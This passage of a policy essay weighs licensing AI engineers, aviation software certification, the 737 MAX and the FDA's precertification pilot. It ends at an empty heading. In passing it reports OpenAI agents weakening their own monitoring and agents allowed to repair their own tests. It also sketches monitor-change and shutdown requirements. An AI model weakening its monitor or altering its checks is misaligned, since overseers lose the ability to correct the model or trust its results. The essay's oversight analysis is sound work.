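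Texas closed the experience-only route in 2006. For the next seven years, software engineers who wanted a licence had to take another discipline's exam. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the PE exams, agreed to create one for software after ten state boards wrote in support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The software exam opened in 2013 and ran once a year.

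In its first five sittings, 81 people took the Professional Engineer (PE) exam in software engineering. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) must review any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row, and the software exam never came close to 50. *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), a report by the National Society of Professional Engineers, lists 15 first-time candidates for the software exam in April 2017, compared with 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering and 317 for chemical engineering. In February 2018 the NCEES board decided to end the software exam after the April 2019 sitting.

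Tim Miller, who directed the exams, told NSPE that few software graduates even took the fundamentals exam, which they had to pass first. He added that candidates were hard to attract when the state boards were not regulating the profession. IEEE-USA also blamed the fundamentals exam, saying that many competent software engineers had the wrong background for it. It pointed the remaining candidates to the computer engineering exam, which still covers some software.

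The closure shows that few engineers will sit two exams for a licence they don't need. It is weak evidence about whether compulsory licensing would improve software, because no state tried it. But supporters failed in two decades to persuade any legislature to make the licence compulsory, which should worry anyone who proposes compulsory licensing for AI engineers.

### The case for licensing AI engineers

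Chinmayi Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, proposes in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that engineers be required to hold a licence, preferably federal, to build commercial AI products. They would train at accredited universities and prove their competence before entering the field. A board of practitioners and lay members would define AI engineering, set technical and ethical standards, and suspend or expel engineers who broke them. NSPE (2023) takes a similar position but limits it to people who design, develop or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety. NSPE represents licensed engineers, so it would benefit if more engineers were licensed.

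Sharma would exempt research from the scheme, as medicine does with laboratory scientists who treat no patients. Research is hard to separate from product work at a frontier developer, where the same people train a model, test it and turn it into a product. An agent can also break into someone else's system while still in testing.

The proposal assumes, first, that there is a body of knowledge to examine. Sharma's best evidence is the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reviewers found basic errors in how these tools had been trained and tested. One review of 62 models for reading chest scans found none fit for clinical use. An exam could cover such errors, including testing a model on the data used to train it.

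Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard, because the field is young and has no consensus on good practice. Sharma replies that licensing would force the field to develop that consensus, and adds that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work. But trials have measured what those drugs do to patients, and nobody has comparable evidence for most methods of keeping a frontier model from misbehaving. An examiner could therefore write a fair exam on data handling and statistics today, but on the control of highly capable agents she could ask only about current practice, and the answers would be out of date before the usual three-year revision.

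The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, commented on an earlier version of the proposal. He saw the appeal but wrote that "it never seemed feasible", and he was not sure it was feasible now. He did not explain his doubts, but his readers offered many reasons for doubt. One of them, on the subject of examinations, argued that licensing suits fields that move slowly and agree on best practice.

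Sharma also wants engineers to owe a duty to the public that comes before their duty to their employer. Doctors and architects have such a duty, and their professional bodies forbid some kinds of work even when both the client and the state want it done. Kennedy and Vardi had already objected to this comparison for software. They argued that civil engineers often sell their services directly to the public or the government, whereas most software is made by companies, which can tell a competent programmer from a charlatan without the state's help. This addresses incompetence but not Sharma's main complaint, that companies tell competent engineers to cut corners. Adrian Gropper, commenting on Schneier's post, suggested licensing the people who apply AI on behalf of clients, since doctors need licences to prescribe drugs but most drug company staff don't need one to make them. That would give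 the duty to people with clients to protect, but not to the engineers who decide how a model behaves.

A duty to the public has little effect unless the engineer can refuse an order. In Sharma's example, a hospital tells a doctor to see twice as many patients, and the doctor can answer that this would be malpractice. Similarly, if the profession prohibited releasing the weights of highly capable models, Meta could not order its engineers to do it. An engineer who resigned could take her licence to another employer or start a company.

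But a refusal stops a project only if the employer cannot find someone else to do the work. That requires a clear rule that binds every eligible engineer, and a law that makes it illegal to do the work without such an engineer. Developers abroad could still carry on. The same law would let the profession keep competitors out, which was the main complaint among Schneier's readers. Sharma shares this concern, noting that American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She suggests that the board could have equal numbers of practising and non-practising AI engineers, and that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce antitrust law against it.

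Malpractice liability would give the standards force in court. Knight and Leveson reported that American courts had consistently refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because software engineering was not a licensed profession. A licence would remove that obstacle. Knight and Leveson saw this as a danger because juries and insurers might end up deciding what good engineering is, and because malpractice premiums in some professions reached $50,000 a year even for people with clean records.

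Sharma expects employers to pay the premiums, as hospitals do, and expects the law to protect careful engineers. In a malpractice case the court asks whether the defendant followed the accepted practice of the profession, or at least a respectable minority view, and it defers to experts on what that is. Sharma underrates the risk that the accepted practice is itself poor. If every laboratory skips the same test, an engineer who skips it is following accepted practice and is safe from a claim. Liability can enforce good customs only if the profession has them, so Choi's objection applies here too.

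Even a good standard needs someone to enforce it. Sharma concedes that state medical boards are short of staff and money, and that they tolerate poor care as a result. A federal AI board would need engineers capable of judging their peers, and it would have to compete with the companies it regulated to hire them.

### The certificates that individuals can earn now

Several voluntary certificates already exist, but they are mostly for people who govern or check AI. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has a multiple-choice exam in AI governance that covers the basics of how AI works, the laws and standards that apply, and how an organisation should oversee development and use. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers an AI audit credential to people who already hold an auditing qualification, and tests them on AI risk, the operation of AI systems and audit techniques. IEEE,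 an engineering society, runs a programme called CertifAIEd that trains and certifies people to assess AI systems for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy.

These are reasonable qualifications for a compliance officer or a junior member of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit team, but they don't show that the holder can train a model or find a subtle fault in one. Knight and Leveson warned that a voluntary certificate succeeds only if most practitioners and employers accept it, and that the profession had largely ignored earlier ones for software. The AI certificates may do better because companies now need people who know the rules, though knowing the rules is a different skill from engineering.

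### When AI writes the code

All these proposals assume that engineers write the software. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) made that claim about only some senior staff. By June, *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude wrote 80% of the company's production code. At Google, AI generates about 75% of new code, which engineers then review (Jacobs, *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*).

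Katelyn Lesse, who runs Anthropic's platform engineering team of about 200 people, gives the fullest account of what the engineers still do. The Chinese report *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (Yang, 2026) quotes her as saying that Claude writes all of the team's code. The engineers design the systems and verify the results. When the team moved a large codebase from one programming language to another, people designed the checks for whether the new version was correct, and agents did most of the rest. Agents are also allowed to repair tests without human involvement, and the company is considering whether to let them change the main code directly.

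A licence certifying skill in writing code would therefore cover something these engineers rarely do. The useful skills are specifying what a system must do, designing checks that would expose a failure, and recognising when there is too little evidence to release it. An exam could test these skills by giving candidates a machine-written code change with planted faults, or a release file with a crucial test missing. But marking the answers would take judgement, and American examiners abandoned questions that had to be marked that way for fear of legal challenges.

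If an engineer's main contribution is verification and an agent is allowed to repair the tests, she may be relying on evidence that the agent has altered. She would need to know which tests it had changed and why before she could responsibly approve anything.

Even design is moving to machines. Campbell (2026) reported in September that Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work. That work may have no engineer whose decisions a board could examine in the way Sharma imagines. Yang also reports that junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of staff in Anthropic's technical departments between early 2025 and 2026, and from 27% to 9% of technical hires. If a licence requires four years of experience, engineers can qualify only if someone first hires them with none.

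### Who answers for it

Licensing boards for traditional engineers already hold the person who seals a machine's work responsible for it. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as a tool whose output the engineer must review. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) gives engineering companies the same advice.

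The boards differ on how much the engineer must do before signing. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, NSPE's ethics board considered a hypothetical case in which an engineer had AI draft plans for groundwater works, gave them a cursory check and sealed them. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board did not object to the tool itself, but found that the engineer had acted unethically because she was not in "responsible charge", which requires taking an active part from conception to completion, not just reviewing the finished document. The board compared the AI to an intern, whose supervisor sets the constraints and challenges the results.

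North Carolina goes further. The *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) of its Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors require the engineer to be able to reproduce the output without any AI. This is demanding but possible for a drainage plan. At an AI laboratory, no engineer could honestly sign under such a rule, because nobody could rewrite the company's codebase by hand in a useful time, and a trained model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

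The intern comparison better answers the question of authorship. Engineers have always been able to seal designs that other people helped draw. Knight and Leveson point out that when a road or building design goes to a state agency, only the person who authorises it needs a licence, however many others worked on it. Machine-written code can fit this arrangement, because the law can hold a person responsible for code she did not write.

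Requiring one accountable signer also looks more practical than licensing every engineer. Knight and Leveson asked who would need a licence on a software project, and listed requirements writers, coders, testers, librarians and managers. Sharma leaves the same question to her proposed board, including whether compiling training data counts as engineering. With a single signer, the law needs to define only which decisions require a signature, such as releasing a model or giving an agent access to outside systems.

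Sharma herself gives the best argument for the single signer. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer had approved an unsafe change by word of mouth, assuming that a colleague in charge of that part would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held that whoever seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the rule to the person who gives final approval to an AI product. The rule would work even if that person were the only licensed engineer on the project.

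One person can check very little herself. Suppose that agents write 20,000 lines of code a day and that a careful reader covers 300 lines an hour. Reading everything would take about 67 hours, which is full-time work for more than eight engineers. A team of 200 could spare them, but a lone signer working eight hours would get through only 12% of the code and would still have to consider the model itself. She has to rely on checks by other people and, increasingly, by other machines, so it would be dishonest for her to certify that the system is safe. She could reasonably certify narrower facts: that specified tests ran on this exact version, that the results met limits set in advance, and that she has disclosed every known failure.

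The engineer who signs would also need access to the raw results, the authority to stop a release, and protection against dismissal for using that authority. Otherwise the company could choose a signer who would go along with it, or blame the engineer for decisions that executives had made. Requiring every refusal to be recorded where the regulator and the next candidate for signer can read it would make it harder for the company to shop around for a signature. Aviation regulators already authorise individual engineers, some of them employed by the manufacturer, to approve software on the regulator's behalf.

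## Aviation software: reviewing code, and the Boeing 737 MAX

The engineers who approve aircraft software on a regulator's behalf judge it against DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the industry bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies software only as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment, and manufacturers normally follow DO-178C to show that the software is acceptable. DO-178C specifies in advance how much testing is enough, in some cases down to a single line of code, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide.

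### Levels, objectives and independent checks

Engineers start with the whole system and ask what the worst outcome would be if the software failed. They use the answer to assign the software one of five levels, which determines how many objectives the team must meet. An objective is a result the team must back with evidence, for example that the code meets its detailed requirements. The counts below come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. Some other guides count three fewer independent checks at each level from A to D.

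| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Level A adds only two objectives to level B, a strict rule on test coverage and a check on machine instructions that can't be traced to the source code. The number of objectives drops much more between levels C and D. At level D, tests have to cover only the top-level requirements, and the team doesn't have to measure how much of the code they ran. A team that underestimates how serious the worst failure could be can therefore avoid more than half of the objectives before a reviewer has seen any code.

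A check is independent if somebody other than the author carries it out. That person can be a colleague, so ISO's term for it is still a first-party check. At level A, the independent checks include comparing the code with its requirements and confirming the test coverage. At levels C and D, they are mostly quality assurance checks on whether the team followed its own plans.

The team must also link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Following the links in one direction reveals requirements that still lack code or tests, and following them in the other reveals code that has no requirement. That code may be a harmless leftover, but it may also do something nobody asked for.

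The FAA usually divides its own review into four stages. Reviewers examine the plans before most of the work begins, the design and code once a good part of them exists, then the test results, and finally the complete product. At the middle stages they pick some requirements and follow each one through the design, code and tests, rather than reading everything. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) also tells reviewers to check the tools that measure coverage and to read the team's explanations of failed tests. The tutorial, by staff of NASA, the FAA, Boeing and an avionics company, covers the previous edition of the standard, which had the same coverage rules.

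### Four tests instead of eight

Suppose an aircraft should raise its spoilers, the wing panels that help it slow down, if the pilot has armed the system (A) and the wheels are on the ground (B), or if the pilot pulls a lever (C). The code contains the decision "(A and B) or C".

One test that raises the spoilers runs that line and so satisfies statement coverage, which levels A to C require. Statement coverage is a weak check because the same test would also run the line if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Levels A and B also require decision coverage, so the tests must produce both a yes and a no. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself, and four tests are enough to show this.

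| Test | A: system armed | B: wheels on the ground | C: lever pulled | Spoilers go up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 2 and 4 for C. Trying every combination would take 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 tests. For a decision with n separate conditions, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, and trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while trying every combination would take nearly 69 billion, or about 22 years at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues cite real avionics code with decisions that long.

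The rule leaves the tester some choice, and her choice can affect whether the tests catch a mistake. She could replace test 4 with one in which the system is armed, the aircraft is in the air and the pilot pulls the lever. That differs from test 3 only in C, so the four tests would still satisfy MC/DC. But if the programmer had misplaced the brackets and written "A and (B or C)", the faulty code would pass all four tests with full coverage, even though the lever would do nothing unless the pilot had armed the system. The original test 4 would catch this mistake.

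DO-178C also requires testers to work from the requirements. A tester who took her expected results from the faulty code would conclude that the misplaced brackets were correct. The same could happen when one AI agent writes both the code and its tests, unless the tests come from requirements that the agent did not write.

All this is expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers called the rule difficult and its cost exorbitant.

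### Why learned components do not fit

A reviewer who wonders why the spoiler code checks the wheels can look up the requirement behind that check. She cannot do this for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from thousands to billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. The network as a whole is required to recognise a runway, but no requirement covers any individual weight.

Coverage also fails as a check on neural networks. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. The three are engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which would all like to certify such systems. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and every image passes through the same lines of code,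 so full coverage doesn't show whether the network mistakes a motorway for a runway.

Measuring the rate of catastrophic failures through testing alone is impractical. Aviation allows about one such failure in a billion flight hours. To be 95% confident that the rate is low enough, a tester would need to see no failures in about three times that many hours, or roughly 340,000 years of flying. For a "major" failure, the limit is about one in 100,000 hours, so 300,000 hours without a failure would be enough. That is 34 years of flying, which is feasible in simulators if the simulations are realistic. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary software, which is why aviation examines how a team builds critical software as well as how the software performs in tests. With a learned component, much of what reviewers would normally examine is missing.

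The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", which shifts the examination to the data and the training. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the developer defines the conditions in which the network will operate and shows that the data represent them. The developer then tests the network on separate data, estimates how well it will perform on new inputs, and checks that its output stays stable under small disturbances. After that, the developer freezes the network and shows that moving it to the aircraft's computer has not changed its behaviour. Records must link the finished network to the data and training run that produced it.

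EASA does not think this is good enough for the most dangerous uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will initially refuse learned components at levels A and B, and will accept only networks trained on labelled examples before they enter service. A manufacturer cannot get a lower level by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system.

The FAA has preferred to learn from individual applications. Its first notable case was a small neural network from Collins that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the suggestions. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. However, the function was at level D, where DO-178C does not require developers to measure code coverage. The agreement shows that a regulator can approve a neural network, but not how to approve one whose failure could crash the aircraft.

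### How far the regulators had got by late 2026

EASA has published its guidance in stages. Its second concept paper, from March 2024, covered AI that assists people or works alongside them, but EASA warned that the objectives were not yet definitive. A third, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), rule-based AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

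Binding rules are further behind. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) conceded that the usual method of deriving more detailed requirements from each requirement may not fully describe how a learned system behaves.

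The industry's own standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering society, has worked on AI in aviation since 2019 and opened a draft to public comment in August 2025. EUROCAE had earlier hoped to publish the standard by the end of that year. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. A separate document on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

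The delay is understandable, since these bodies are writing rules for aircraft that will fly for decades. But even a finished standard would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Learning assurance begins by describing the conditions in which the system will operate, and nobody can do that for an assistant that answers questions on any subject and uses whatever tools its customers connect.

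### What can still be reviewed at an AI developer

A developer's model is a learned component, but much of the software around it is ordinary code. People or agents wrote that code to do specific things, so a reviewer can trace it to requirements and measure how well the tests cover it. The requirements below are examples and do not come from any existing standard.

| Part of the code | A requirement that a reviewer could trace and test | What a pass would not show |
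|---|---|---|
| Data handling | The software removes every record on the exclusion list before training | Whether the list is complete, or what the remaining data will teach the model |
| Training pipeline | Each released model matches a recorded set of data, code and settings | What the model learned |
| Access control | An agent can use only the passwords and keys assigned to it | What harm it could do with those |
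| Monitoring | Every action an agent takes goes into a log that the agent cannot change | Whether the monitor will recognise a harmful action |
| Shutdown | An authorised person can stop every copy on the company's servers within one minute | Whether anyone will notice the problem in time, or whether copies exist elsewhere |

Such a review could have helped with the incidents in which OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring. Suppose the software allows a change to the monitor if either a staff member requests it (A) and a second person has approved it (B), or someone has declared an emergency (C). This decision has the same logic as the spoiler decision, so the same four tests apply. In test 2, an agent requests an approved change, and the software should refuse. In test 4, the agent makes the request during an emergency, and the software should allow it.

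Test 4 would pass because the code does what the requirement specifies. A thoughtful reviewer would object to the requirement itself, on the grounds that an agent should never be able to change its own monitor, least of all in an emergency. But tracing and coverage measure only whether the code follows the requirement.

A review of an AI company would also go out of date faster than one in aviation, where the developer has to analyse the effects of any change to the approved system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to lapse once its assumptions no longer hold, and new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. That is sensible for access control and monitoring, where someone can undo a sound design in an afternoon.

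### More code than people can review

Reviews of this kind depend on people with time to do them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 they had done so, measured by pull requests (proposed code changes). The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each had about twice as much to review.

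Reviewers coped mainly by doing less per change. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 changes before the order there were 310 after it, and the number without a written human comment rose from roughly 61 to about 245.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that the AI reviewers did a decent job, although He and colleagues caution that many defects don't lead to a reversal. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit its developers' spending on it.

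Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 179 prominent AI developers and other organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, but fewer than 30% of changes from contributors the study calls "fleet operators". Humans reviewed only about 50% of that group's changes in early 2024, before agents could explain the low rate. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI reviewers found it no easier to keep up. It also quotes one company's instructions to its agents, which completely forbid human review of code.

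EASA considers that an aviation software tool needs no approval of its own if somebody independently verifies everything it produces. If people rely on its output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool itself must qualify, to a standard that matches the risk. Under this rule, an AI reviewer that has replaced the human reviewer would need to qualify. An auditor at an AI developer could apply the same rule by asking which changes to access control, monitoring and shutdown no human has read, and what evidence the company has that its AI reviewer catches faults in that kind of code.

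### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s. The engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was steeply raised, so Boeing added a function to the flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 indicated that the nose was far too high. MCAS pushed it down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

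The FAA had left much of the approval work to Boeing. American law has long allowed this, and for decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at manufacturers and supervised them directly. In 2009 Boeing received Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company chose and managed the engineers and the FAA supervised the organisation. Boeing paid the engineers while they acted for the government. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans by November 2016.

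Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when sensors showed both a high nose angle and strong acceleration. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees and a single nose-angle sensor could activate it. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the extension, but the FAA's certification engineers and the staff who decided what training pilots needed said they did not.

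Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and it persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department worth more than $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about the system. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, in 2022.

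Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. That rating made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on one sensor. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic. Investigators for the House of Representatives found that Boeing employees with FAA authority knew of this and did not report it to the FAA.

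The investigations faulted the design of MCAS, not its coding. The software did what Boeing had specified, so tracing and test coverage would have found nothing wrong. Tracing should have caught a different fault on the same aircraft. Boeing's requirements called for a warning whenever the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the supplier's display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. It told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash.

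### What the investigations found

Delegation only partly explains the accident. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, the assumption about pilots' reactions and the missing information in the manual, but also a wrongly calibrated sensor and the airline's handling of faults on earlier flights.

The FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities jointly reviewed the certification of the 737 MAX and found that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Boeing had spread the information across documents that went to separate groups, so nobody at the FAA could easily see how the system had changed. The reviewers also thought that the FAA's office for Boeing had too few experienced staff, and they saw signs that Boeing put undue pressure on the engineers who acted for the FAA.

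A September 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee was harsher. It accused Boeing of concealing information and the FAA of failing in its oversight, and described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who answered reported undue pressure.

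These findings point to two failures. Some people at the FAA lacked information that Boeing had, and more staff would not necessarily have fixed that. But some Boeing engineers had the information and the authority to act on it, and still did not raise the alarm. Anyone who proposes to let an AI developer's employees certify its models would have to address both failures.

### The case for delegation

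The practical argument for delegation is strong. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The order of magnitude is plausible, although the FAA was defending its own system. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 people at Boeing who worked under the delegation. Many of the people at Boeing understood the aircraft better than any government employee could, because they worked on it every day.

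A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that delegation was sound in principle and had contributed to a very good safety record. It recommended improving the system and warned against dismantling it. European states likewise designate private bodies to assess many products.

The argument justifies delegating much of the work, but not all of it. To examine MCAS, the FAA needed only a few experts, not 10,000 people, as long as those experts knew that the system could now move the tail four times as far as before in response to a single sensor. Delegation works only if the regulator keeps enough expertise to recognise which parts it should examine itself, and that is difficult if most of the experts work for the manufacturer.

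In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about any system that can move the controls without the pilot, including later changes to it. The FAA must review the assumptions about pilots' behaviour behind a new critical feature before it delegates any finding on that feature. It also approves each engineer a manufacturer selects to act for the FAA, and assigns advisers whom those engineers can contact directly. The law bars managers from interfering with the engineers' work and extends protection to manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

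The act also set up a panel of experts to examine the safety culture of companies with delegated powers. The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found that a reorganisation had made it harder for managers to interfere with the engineers who act for the FAA, but that Boeing could still retaliate against those engineers through their pay and layoff ranking.

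## The FDA's precertification pilot: approving the developer instead of the product

The FAA lets Boeing's engineers do much of the approval work, but it still certifies each type of aircraft. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, began exploring a system in which it would appraise companies that make medical software and let those that did well sell some products without FDA review. The five-year pilot is the closest historical test of certifying software developers in place of their products.

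### Why the FDA wanted a new approach

Software can be a medical device by itself, for example when it looks for signs of disease in a scan. The American system for regulating devices dates from 1976 and suits hardware better than software. The FDA noted in *Software Precertification Program* (2019), its working model for the scheme, that hardware makers change their products every few months or years, while software developers change theirs every few weeks or months. If a significant change needs a new application, a company may have to wait for permission to release an improvement.

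Applications also contained a lot of repetition. Many of the documents that reviewers read for each product described how the company developed software in general. The FDA hoped to examine these practices once for each company and use the result for all of that company's products.

The FDA chose nine companies from 103 applicants, as Brennan (2017) reported in *Apple, Verily and J&J Among 9 Selected for FDA Digital Health Pilot*. RAPS's *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health* lists them as Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The agency had a legal reason to stop at nine, because federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to request the same information from ten or more parties.

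### Five principles and two levels

Under the working model, a company would first choose which of its business units to put forward. This was reasonable because units of a large company can differ a lot, but it also let a company leave out its weakest unit.

FDA staff, or later a private body accredited by the FDA, would then spend two to five days appraising the unit against five "excellence principles". Product quality covered development, testing and maintenance. Patient safety meant treating safety as critical in every decision. Clinical responsibility covered medical evidence, labelling and ease of use, and cybersecurity responsibility covered protection against attacks. Proactive culture meant monitoring how products performed and learning from it.

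The principles rested on twelve areas of practice, such as risk management and change control. The company would explain how it handled each area and choose its own measures of success. For change control, it might count old bugs that came back after updates. Appraisers would talk to staff and follow selected products through development. The FDA stressed that the appraisal was not an audit and that its main purpose was not to find violations.

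A company that did well on all five principles would get Level 1 if it had a limited record of delivering products, and Level 2 if it had a proven one. The level and the product's risk determined how much review the product needed. Risk depended on how serious the patient's condition was and how much the medical decision relied on the software.

| Risk category | Example | New product | Major change |
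|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Diagnoses a life-threatening condition | Lighter review | Lighter review |
| III | Diagnoses a serious condition | Lighter review | Level 1: lighter review; Level 2: none |
| II | Diagnoses a minor condition | Level 1: lighter review; Level 2: none | None |
| I | Offers information about a minor condition | None | None |

Minor changes would have needed no review in any category. The boldest proposal would have let a Level 2 company make a major change to category III software, such as software that diagnoses serious conditions, without asking the FDA first.

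In the lighter review, FDA staff would skip most documents about the development process and focus on the medical algorithm, the clinical evidence, and the hazards and security threats specific to the product. The company might demonstrate the software or share its test logs. Even for a product exempt from review, the company would send a description so that FDA staff could confirm the risk category.

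After release, the company would monitor patients' health, users' experience and the product's accuracy, reliability and security. It would send the FDA trends and summaries, generally without the raw data. Recurring safety problems, a merger or a move into a new field of medicine could lead to another appraisal.

In one FDA example, a company makes software that helps radiologists find disease. The company tracks how often the software reports disease and the radiologist disagrees, notices the rate rising, and traces the problem to a defect. This measure is useful, but it would not reveal disease that the software had missed. Since companies chose most of their own measures, the FDA would have had to check every monitoring plan for such gaps.

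### The objections and the FDA's replies

In October 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the FDA's commissioner. They supported new rules for digital health but worried about a scheme that certified developers "rather than the products themselves", as Warren's office put it in *Warren, Murray, Smith Press FDA on Oversight of Digital Health Devices* (2018). They asked about the scheme's legal basis, how companies would qualify, and whether the FDA could monitor products after release. The FDA's general answer was that products from precertified companies would have to meet the same legal standard of safety and effectiveness as other products. It also promised to test whether the new route gave equivalent assurance.

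The legal objection had the most effect. Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* reported that at least one medical technology group thought the FDA needed approval from Congress. The FDA conceded that it might need new powers for the full scheme, but decided to run the pilot under De Novo, an existing procedure for new types of device with low to moderate risk. In a companion document, also titled *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the agency argued that the appraisal and a shortened application would together meet all the legal requirements. McCarty (2019), in *FDA falls back to de novo path for software pre-cert*, objected that companies would face an appraisal as well as a traditional review.

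Others complained that the plan was vague. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises device companies, wrote in *How many companies stand to benefit from the FDA Pre-Cert program?* that the plan was only about 70% complete. Commenters asked the FDA to interpret the five principles consistently. The FDA promised to do so and to build a library of measures, but it still wanted companies to choose how to demonstrate excellence. Those aims conflict because an appraiser cannot easily compare companies that measure different things.

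FDA Law Blog's *Updates to FDA's Software Pre-Certification Program* observed that the principles closely resembled the quality rules that device makers already had to follow. The FDA intended the appraisal to go further, particularly on cybersecurity and clinical responsibility. But if the overlap was as large as the blog suggested, the FDA would have learned little from an appraisal that it could not have learned from an ordinary inspection.

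### What the pilot tested and found

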